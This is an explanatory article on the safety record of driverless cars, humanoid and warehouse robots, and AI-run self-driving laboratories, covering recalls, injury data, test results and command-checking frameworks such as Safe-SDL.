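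On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall for 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and has set no date for doing so.

### One mistake in many cars

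Of the 24 events in the two recalls, 15 happened on three days, a small-scale example of cars with the same software failing in the same way. Near Burlingame, for example, three cars entered the same closure.

Shared software also made the repair fast. In an ordinary recall, a carmaker writes to owners and waits for them to visit a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and updated all of them in two weeks. Showing that the correction worked would take much longer than distributing it. If the cars had been wrongly entering one closure in 1,000, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show an improvement with 95% confidence. Waymo resumed freeway rides nine days after the first cars received the new software.

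The June update may have prevented many errors despite the later events, which may have involved kinds of closure it didn't cover. The recalled fleet also grew by 16% between June and November, so the cars probably met more closures. Outsiders can't tell whether the error rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, and the June filing doesn't include that number.

Waymo took its cars off freeways both times, and this worked. Safety engineers call this narrowing the operational design domain. It is a crude measure, but it doesn't depend on the software recognizing a construction zone.

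### Why the average doesn't reveal these failures

A danger can be serious enough to justify a ban but barely change how a fleet's overall crash record compares with that of human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closures its cars entered in the fall, and its crash comparison excludes freeways. Even if each of the 24 events had injured someone and Waymo had counted them all, its total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 207, still 80% below the human estimate.

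The comparison also counts crashes rather than injured people, so a car that hit five road workers at 65 miles per hour would count as one crash, the same as a car whose passenger had a sore neck.

Many crashes on ordinary streets happen because a human driver is drunk, texting or tired, and Waymo's cars remove those causes. The cars' remaining mistakes often occur in situations that are rare on any one trip but easy for a person to understand, such as a police car weaving across lanes to slow traffic. In line with this pattern, California banned the cars where they had repeatedly failed and let them continue on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong.

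### Flooded roads, school buses and hand signals

Like freeway closures, flooded roads caused trouble for driverless cars. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The cars had detected the water, so the error was in deciding to drive on. NHTSA recorded that Waymo was still developing a permanent fix and had meanwhile tightened its weather limits and changed its maps.

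Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash, since children may be crossing. The affected cars already had corrected software by the time of the filing. But in November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had failed, because most of the violations it knew of had happened afterward (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

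Waymo's other November recall involved police officers directing traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked the officer from view, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the fleet by November 6, before it filed the recall. Given the experience with freeways and school buses, it is too early to call the problem solved.

### What remote assistance can do

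When Waymo's software can't interpret a scene, the car can contact a person in a remote center. That person supplies information, such as whether an officer is waving the car through, and the software continues to drive. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over the network. Waymo says an independent audit found that its program follows good industry practice.

Remote assistance works best when the car is already stopped. If remote staff take ten seconds to answer, a car at 65 miles per hour travels 290 meters in that time and could be well inside a construction zone. The June recall reflects this limit, because Waymo made remote staff better able to help cars that had entered a freeway construction zone but still relied on the software to keep cars out.

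The number of staff matters too. If 3,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help every two hours, they will make 1,500 requests an hour, enough to keep 12 or 13 people busy. A team of 20 could handle that comfortably. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights in part of a city and 500 cars each need help every five minutes, those cars alone would make 6,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 50 people busy.

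In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo said afterward that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people during a surge.

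If the connection fails, the car has to reach a safe state without help. A communication fault is one suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

Federal crash data don't show how much remote staff contribute to a driverless car's safety. Teoh and colleagues found that the database uses one category for both remote driving and remote assistance. Companies also filled in that category differently. Every crash listed with a remote operator and nobody in the car involved a car from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. Waymo uses remote assistance, but its driverless crashes were listed with no operator.

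### Other operators publish too little

US companies must report crashes of driverless vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Little can be learned from crash reports alone. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that a person would report them to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's higher share could mean that its crashes were worse or that it had fewer minor ones. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

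*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, because mileage data is missing. This can reveal a particular weakness, but not how safe a company is overall. In the IIHS data, for instance, 29% of Cruise's more serious driverless crashes were side impacts, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Cruise's larger share could reflect a higher rate of side impacts or a lower rate of other crashes.

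The IIHS study ends in 2024, so it includes none of Tesla's passenger trips in Austin, which began in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. A count of Tesla's crashes since then would be useful only with the number of miles the cars drove and how many of those miles had an employee on board who could intervene. Crash data from privately owned Teslas can't replace these figures, because a human driver has to supervise the driver-assistance system and prevents some of the crashes it would otherwise cause. Comparisons over time are also unreliable because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so a company could report fewer crashes after that date without driving any better.

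US crash reports don't cover Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go. Crash rates alone wouldn't be enough either. Police reported no injuries in the Wuhan stoppage, so a count of injury crashes would leave it out. Regulators would need Baidu to publish data on stoppages as well as crashes and miles driven.

Driverless trucks have the shortest record. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in 2025. Its trucks work mainly on freeways, so Waymo's good results on city streets are weak evidence of how they will perform, but Waymo's trouble with construction zones is directly relevant. A fully loaded US truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 16 times as much as one of Waymo's taxis, and carries proportionally more energy at the same speed.

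A small truck fleet also needs time to gather evidence. By the rule of three, two million driverless miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate was below about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, roughly the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers on city streets. Human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways, so a truck company would have to drive considerably farther to show that its trucks were as safe as human drivers there.

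## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Industrial robots spent their first decades behind fences, whereas driverless cars have shared the road with people from the start. Newer types of robot lack some of the protection that fenced robots have. A fenced arm stands in one place and repeats a path that an engineer has checked. Nobody is within reach while it moves, and it stays upright when the power goes off.

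| Change | What it gives up | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that drives around | A known location | Scanners on the robot, speed limits and marked routes |
| An arm that shares a bench with people | Distance from people | Limits on force, pressure and speed |
| A learned model in control | A path that engineers checked in advance | Limits that hold whatever path the model chooses |
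| Two legs | A stable pose without power | A controlled way to get down, or empty space around the robot |
| A private home | Trained people and a supervised site | Protection that also works for children and visitors |

Some of these changes can happen without the others. Many of Amazon's shelf-carrying robots move within areas closed to staff, and people pick the goods at stations along the edge. A humanoid in a family home involves all of the changes except, perhaps, sharing a bench. It also has no systems integrator, the firm that fits a robot to a particular workplace and is responsible for the safety of the whole installation.

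Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids will start working outside safety cages within about 18 months. Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier interviewed, thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to such companies, so Cass has a commercial interest in this view, but the driverless-car record shows how long that work takes.

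### A car plant and 30 homes

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced results from two working Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers, which carmakers call kitting. One model tracked the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

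Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the pace of the line, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 80% in the first case and about 95% in the second. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line (quoted in 宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026).

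Figure published much more about its test of Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it kept the toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the three tasks. The robots had practiced the tasks elsewhere, so the test measured whether they could repeat them in unfamiliar homes.

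Figure also tested how much Index, its human-behavior data, contributed. Contributors in 108 countries upload the videos in Index, which show people doing everyday tasks. Figure trained one set of models on Index and then the three chores, and another on the chores alone. Everything else was the same. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind. The counts below come from Figure's charts, which Park (2026) reproduces in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

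| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy up toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the quilt in place, with the quilt spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

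Figure's text gives 9% for the models without Index, although its counts come to 8.3%. Partly finished chores earned no credit. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, far longer than most people need. If someone had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure.

The comparison is good evidence that videos of people can teach a robot skills that carry over to new homes, but weaker evidence that the robot is ready for customers. 爱范儿 points out that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego bricks on a carpet or a charging cable between sofa cushions. A robot that fails at 44% of its chores would also leave many of them for its owner to finish.

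Researchers are also testing whether general-purpose language models can control robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of robots including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. In some tests the models commanded the motors directly, and in others they gave higher-level instructions. The task gets harder as the model handles more of the control. Telling a robot to walk to the table is much easier to get right than the motor movements that keep it balanced on the way.

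Skeptics have often underestimated this progress. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations. The designer of these tasks, which belong to a set of very hard manual tasks, had expected both to require a sense of force, he told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. To provide demonstrations, a person operates the robot remotely through a task, often hundreds of times, and a model learns to copy the movements.

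Understanding AI argues that the most impressive demonstrations still cover tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, and that no robot can yet switch between jobs and learn new ones as a worker can. Helix 2.5 is a partial exception because it works in unfamiliar homes. But Figure trained a separate version for each of the three chores, so the robot's range is still narrow. In other companies' demonstrations, remote operators also do some of the work. When the Wall Street Journal tested Neo, 1X's home humanoid, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot for every task, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Demo vs Reality Tracker* (2026).

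### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The Mercedes robot's 96% and Figure's 56% are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in what they count as one success. If a robot puts each toy away correctly 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it clears a room of 14 toys only 42% of the time ($0.94^{14}$), which is close to Helix 2.5's 40%. A company could describe that robot as 94% or 42% successful, depending on whether it counted toys or rooms. Google DeepMind's 96% could refer to single brackets. If so, a robot that filled a container with ten brackets would make at least one mistake in about a third of containers.

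The settings also differ. The developers had spent weeks training the model for the bracket task, and the brackets were the same sort of part each time, while Figure changed the home, the furniture and the objects.

Even one robot's scores vary widely. In July 2026, an Apollo running the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It scored 32% on a task with a dustpan. In November, Google DeepMind published another dustpan test, in which Gemini Robotics 2.5 scored 52% and the older model used for comparison scored zero, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The hands, the brush or the older model may have changed between the two tests. The November comparison still suggests a large improvement, and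 the score for closing a toolbox lid rose from zero to 93%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is designing a shared test for humanoids that includes handling objects in confined spaces. It plans to give the equipment to American manufacturers and regional test centers and to publish the designs. Until companies use such a test, buyers can learn more from a trial at their own site than from comparing published percentages.

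### What a 4% failure rate costs

Suppose a robot handles one bracket every 20 seconds, and each failure takes a worker two minutes to put right, including the walk. If $c$ is the time per bracket, $f$ the failure rate and $r$ the recovery time, the average time per bracket is

$$c + fr = 20 + 0.04 \times 120 = 24.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

The robot therefore loses about a fifth of its output, and a worker spends about a fifth of the shift helping it.

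| Success rate | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Worker's time per robot | Most robots one worker could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 46 | 93 minutes | 5 |
| 99% | 14 | 27 minutes | 17 |
| 99.9% | 1 or 2 | 3 minutes | 167 |

The last column assumes that no two robots ever fail at once, so the real numbers would be lower. The effect of a stoppage also depends on what happens downstream. If 50 people work on a line that stops whenever the robot does, 93 minutes of stoppages waste about 77 hours of their time in one shift. A stock of filled containers between the robot and the line would prevent most of that loss.

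These figures assume that somebody notices each failure. A dropped bracket is easy to see, but a wrong bracket in the right container may end up in a car. A robot that can detect and correct its own mistakes could be useful even at a 96% success rate. One that needs a person to correct each mistake may save little labor, and it brings that person within reach of the machine 46 times a shift.

### What injury records show

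One of the main dangers of industrial robots is being struck while repairing one or restarting it after a fault. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in federal records. Most involved fixed robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. In South Korea in 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers crushed a man who was inspecting its sensor because, according to news reports, it had misidentified him as a box.

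In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) studied non-fatal injuries using the severe-injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. They found 77 accidents with robots, 54 involving fixed robots and 23 involving mobile ones. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

These numbers are small, but employers have to file such reports only for amputations, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital. Nobody records how many hours people spend near robots, so there is no injury rate to compare with that of other machines. Similarly, Tesla's crash counts don't give a crash rate without mileage.

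Robots can also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, compared US regions that adopted different numbers of industrial robots. Regions where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. They also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, perhaps because people had lost their jobs to robots.

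Results from warehouses are less favorable. *How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (Evans, 2020), an investigation for the news organization Reveal, used internal company records from 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were more than 50% more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. Amazon disputed this and said it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other companies. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses but 77% more of the less severe ones. The two findings may be compatible, because Evans counted an injury as serious even if it led only to lighter duties.

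The likely cause of the minor injuries is the pace of work. When robots bring the shelves, workers no longer walk long distances but stand in one place and repeat the same reaching and lifting movements faster. A robot could meet every limit on force and distance, never touch anyone, and still contribute to these injuries. An employer can reduce the injuries by setting a slower pace, but this makes the robots less profitable.

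There is much less evidence on humanoids and robots controlled by machine learning. In November 2025, CNBC reported a lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety, who claimed that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. An incident like the one he described would not appear in severe-injury reports, because nobody was hurt.

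Those reports also have no standard entry for whether a learned model controlled the robot, and they leave out private homes. Figure's own test counted safety interventions as failures, but its success rates don't separate them from dropped toys and badly folded towels. A separate count of interventions would be more useful for judging safety than the overall rate of 56%, and publishing it would take the company little effort.

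### When a robot falls

A humanoid can hurt someone simply by falling over. To estimate the speed, treat a robot of height $L$ as a rigid pole that tips over without its feet slipping. As it falls, its potential energy turns into rotation:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mgL = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}mL^2\right)\omega^2,$$

where $m$ is its mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\omega$ its rate of rotation at the floor. The head then lands at a speed of

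$$v = \omega L = \sqrt{3gL}.$$

For a robot 1.7 meters tall, this is about 7 meters per second, 28 times the limit of 0.25 meters per second in the earlier kitchen robot example. From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, which leaves a person little time to step away. A real robot bends at the joints and may fall more slowly, but it may be carrying a heavy box.

Cutting the power can cause such a fall. Machine designers already distinguish between a stop that cuts power at once and one that brings the machine to rest under control before cutting power. A humanoid usually needs the second kind. It could squat or kneel, put down its load if there is time, and switch off only when it can no longer topple.

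The motors, the battery and the balance controller must therefore keep working during an emergency. In Helix 02, a learned network handles balance, so a controlled stop might depend on the kind of software the safety system is supposed to guard against. Engineers could add a simpler backup controller that only lowers the robot. It would still have to work from almost any posture, including halfway up a step, and it could not help if a leg motor had failed.

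Keeping people away from humanoid robots reduces the need to trust their software. If 1,000 humanoids each work 16 hours a day and fall once every 1,000 hours, there would be 16 falls a day. If someone is within reach of a falling robot 1% of the time, a robot would fall near a person about once every six days. Keeping everyone at least a body length away would prevent most of these injuries, but it would restore much of the separation that fences provide. People would need to stay even farther away if the robot stumbles forward before it falls.

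Designers can also reduce the harm from a fall. A robot that weighs 30 kilograms instead of 70 lands at about the same speed but with less than half the energy, and padding spreads the impact. Designers can also replace the legs with a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. The robot can then no longer climb stairs, but many factories and warehouses have flat floors. Sorting brackets at a bin requires good hands and arms, but there is little evidence that it requires legs.

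### The case for deployment, and what companies have installed

The best argument for these machines is that they can do work that injures people or that employers can't find anyone to do. US warehouses record injuries at roughly twice the average rate for private industry, and much of the work is lifting, so robots that lift heavy boxes could spare many people back injuries. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an industry body, estimated in 2024 that US manufacturers would need 3.8 million workers by 2033 and might leave 1.9 million of those jobs unfilled, though such forecasts depend partly on the wages employers are willing to pay.

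A humanoid robot might also fit into a building designed for people, so the owner wouldn't have to rebuild the site around conveyors. That advantage is more likely to justify the risk of the robot falling in a cramped old building with stairs than in a modern warehouse.

In November 2026, the logistics company GXO and Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. How many they deploy depends on trials that begin in 2027, in which the robots will pick, pack, sort and move goods in working warehouses. Each use has to meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operation, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The first deployment under the plan is due in North America in late 2027. The full 1,000 would be a thousandth of the number of robots Amazon already has.

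Existing humanoid projects are much smaller:

- At a GXO warehouse, Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods, according to Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026).
- At a BMW plant, Figure 02 worked 1,250 hours over about ten months and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the number of newer Figure 03 robots there at 40.
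- At Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, Boston Dynamics' Atlas has sorted roof-rack parts in a field test. New Market Pitch gives 2028 as the target for wider use, and notes that Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, so it is not an independent customer.
- SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 250 robots from the Chinese maker Unitree are doing some kind of labor.

The BMW total comes to about 125 hours a month, less than one person working full time. Sacra reports that electronics problems in the forearm and wrist led Figure to redesign those parts. The tote and car counts also give little information about how often people had to step in. If a worker had to help Digit once every 25 totes, for instance, 100,000 totes would mean 4,000 interventions.

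Speed is another limit. Techstrong cites a Financial Times report that the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, is 30% to 50% as productive as a person on selected tasks. It would need 16 hours at 50%, or almost 27 at 30%, to do what a person does in eight, so at the lower rate it couldn't match one worker's shift even by running all day and night. Such a robot might still be worth using for dangerous work or work that nobody wants to do.

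GXO's conditions are sensible for this reason. Other employers would learn more from the trials if the companies published the hours worked and the number of human interventions, falls and injuries.

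## Laboratories that run their own experiments

Self-driving laboratories endanger bystanders less than driverless cars or humanoid robots do, and more of their problems come from the experiment itself. A laboratory robot can make every movement correctly and still mix the wrong liquids, use up a scarce material or produce a false result.

### From a goal to the next experiment

A person sets a goal, such as finding a thin film that carries electric charge well. Software chooses an experiment and translates it into instructions for each machine. The machines carry out the experiment and measure the product, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next experiment. The review *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes an early example, Ada, which mixed inks, spread them into films and heated the films. Ada then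 photographed the films, measured how they absorbed light and conducted electricity, and estimated how easily charge moved through them.

Ada chose its next film by Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that weighs promising experiments against unexplored ones. For each possible experiment $x$, the software predicts a score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule picks the experiment with the highest value of

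$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the software favors the unknown. Suppose a film heated to 100 °C has a predicted score of 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and a film heated to 140 °C has a predicted score of 7 with an uncertainty of 2. With $\kappa$ at 1, the totals are 8.5 and 9, so the laboratory tries 140 °C. If that film turns out badly, the predictions for similar temperatures fall, and the next choice will probably be closer to 100 °C.

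In Ada, people fixed the procedure and the software chose only the values to try. Fixed automation leaves even less to software. A hospital analyzer, for example, runs the same blood test on every sample.

Newer laboratories use language-model agents, which can also write procedures or methods of analysis. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes SynAgent, a system that ran 18 experiments on films of a battery material and wrote its own routines for analyzing the measurements. It found that good crystals grew only between 650 and 690 °C. An optimizer would typically have returned the best sample without an explanation. Writing procedures that a robot can carry out is harder. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, which turns plain-language requests into robot instructions, could fully run only two of its five test experiments on the physical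 robot.

### A-Lab and its disputed materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Robotic arms move samples between stations for preparation, heating and X-ray measurement. Software checks the X-ray pattern for the target compound and changes the recipe if the compound hasn't formed. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review, reports that A-Lab made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

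*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines the products and concludes that none was new. Much of the dispute concerns how atoms are arranged. In a crystal that contains two metals, the metals may alternate in a regular pattern or share the same positions at random. A-Lab's targets were predicted materials with regular arrangements. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with random arrangements. X-rays can't always distinguish the two, especially when the metals have similar numbers of electrons. For other products, the X-ray data fitted mixtures of known compounds better than the target.

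In a January 2026 correction, A-Lab's developers wrote that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science" (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds and left four uncertain. They dropped one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake.

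The correction largely accepts the complaint about novelty but rejects the claim that most of the identifications were wrong. The developers made the 36 confirmations themselves, though outside reviewers checked them. If A-Lab's software wrongly reports that a compound was made, the search for that compound ends, because A-Lab changes a recipe only when the software detects a failure.

### GPT-5 and cheaper protein

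In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them in plates with 384 small wells, and an instrument measured how much of a green-glowing protein each well produced. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls. The laboratory ran 480 plates over six rounds in six months.

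A program checked GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. It rejected designs that used unavailable reagents or forbidden volumes, or that broke rules on controls and replicates. Because some designs failed this check, GPT-5 had to produce twice as many as the laboratory needed. Ginkgo's staff had prepared the robots' instructions. Like Ada, the project therefore optimized recipes within set limits, although here a language model chose them.

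The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes after the robots had identified promising recipes. A large improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the web, data-analysis tools and a paper on the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so it isn't clear how much of the gain was due to the model. The recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best to make 12 others, they could detect nine of them.

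They found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 added so many reagents that the wells exceeded their planned volume. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what was probably the same plate. The model had set the amount of water to a negative number, and Ginkgo's staff ran the experiment anyway with slightly more liquid. In the other plate, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanoliters to microliters, which left only two sugars in each well. Neither mistake was dangerous, but both designs had passed the check. The team added a rule against overfilled wells only after the first error.

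### Agents that build missing skills

Ginkgo's robots could already carry out all of GPT-5's instructions. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to give a laboratory abilities it lacked. Their main test was to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light shines on them. The agents used photographs, model numbers and the machines' software interfaces to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory that the system updates with data from the real one. They used the twin to plan how a robotic arm would carry a plate of samples from a pipetting robot to a sealing machine and then to an instrument that measures light.

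The simulation was accurate enough for carrying the plate across the laboratory but not for fitting it into a slot with millimeter precision. The agents worked out these precise movements on the real robot, using cameras and force sensors. For example, the arm could lower an object until it touched the holder, shift it sideways and push again once the resistance fell. When a sequence worked repeatedly, an agent saved it as an ordinary program. The robot could then run it without waiting for the language model, and the agent took over again only in situations the program didn't cover.

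The pipetting robot carried out 236 commands, and the arm then moved the plate in 19 stages. The instrument kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and recorded the strongest glow in the most alkaline mixtures. People had approved the plan, prepared the solutions and loaded them into the plate the robot drew from. In another test, the system lacked a vial holder, so it designed one, made it on a 3D printer and installed it with a robotic arm.

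These demonstrations show that agents can do some of the work of an automation engineer, but they don't show how reliably. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agents couldn't tell success from failure. On another platform, the cameras couldn't show how deep a needle should go, and an operator had to help. Agents also made assumptions when they should have asked, and people had to step in when two agents kept repeating their disagreement. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether later tasks take less human effort than earlier ones.

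### Valid code, wrong result

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the difference between a command that a computer accepts and one that is safe to carry out. "Add 100 microliters" is a valid command whether the well is empty or almost full, and whether the liquid is water or something that reacts violently with the contents. A chemist at the bench might notice the problem, but these laboratories may run overnight with nobody present.

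*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that must run every block of commands in simulation before a robot can start. In a test with harmless dyes, an agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the command because the tips span 72.0 millimeters and the trough is 71.2 millimeters long. The agent then switched to seven tips.

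The simulator didn't detect a subtler fault in a test where an agent tried to halve the strength of four dyes 11 times in a row. The pipette tips were too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so they carried too much of it to the next step. For three of the dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. This error compounds, so at 1.45 per step, the dye after 11 steps is about 60 times weaker than at the start instead of 2,048 times weaker, which makes it about 34 times too strong.

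The agent detected the discrepancy in the measurements but attributed it to poor mixing. A person found the causes by watching a side-view video. The agent then raised the tips by 1.5 millimeters and changed how they mixed the liquid, which brought the dilution factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. If the liquid had been a drug and nobody had checked the dilution, the laboratory could have reported the effects of the wrong dose.

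A spoiled experiment also uses up materials. Software developers can repeat a failed test at almost no cost, but Smith and colleagues found that reagents and other supplies cost an autonomous laboratory more than staff do. Some samples, such as tissue from a particular patient, may be irreplaceable.

A laboratory's product can be hazardous even if nothing goes wrong. A driverless taxi has finished its job once it completes its trip safely, but a laboratory that makes quantum dots from cadmium, a toxic metal, still has to store or dispose of them.

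### Checking a command in six steps

*Safe-SDL* turns each stated limit on temperature, pressure, volume or another quantity into a condition $c_i(x) \le 0$ on the laboratory's state $x$. If a well holds $V$ microliters and may hold at most 200, the condition is $V - 200 \le 0$. Control barrier functions, the filters described earlier for robots, can keep a continuous process such as heating within its limits.

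Separate commands go through a protocol called CRUTD. Suppose the well already contains 150 microliters of water and the AI asks for another 100.

| Step | What the system does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Records the request and the reasoning behind it | The AI asks for another 100 microliters |
| Read | Reserves the equipment and records its current state | The well contains 150 microliters |
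| Undergo | Simulates the whole operation | The volume would reach 250 microliters |
| Test | Compares the simulation with the limits | The system rejects the request, and the AI asks for 40 instead |
| Do | Sends the command and monitors the sensors | After the new request passes, the robot adds 40 microliters |
| Confirm | Compares the result with the target and releases the equipment | The well contains 190 microliters |

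The simulation covers the whole operation because a process can pass through a dangerous state on its way to a safe one. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI planned to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted that the mixture would overheat, so the system rejected the plan, and the AI changed it to add the catalyst over 30 minutes.

These checks depend on an accurate record of the laboratory. If an earlier step had added 30 microliters without recording it, the well would contain 180, and adding the approved 40 would overflow it. CRUTD also borrows the database practice of grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but a laboratory can't unmix two liquids when an operation stops halfway. *Safe-SDL* bases its argument mainly on accounts of existing laboratories and on benchmarks in which language models often missed hazards, rather than on a trial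 of the six steps.

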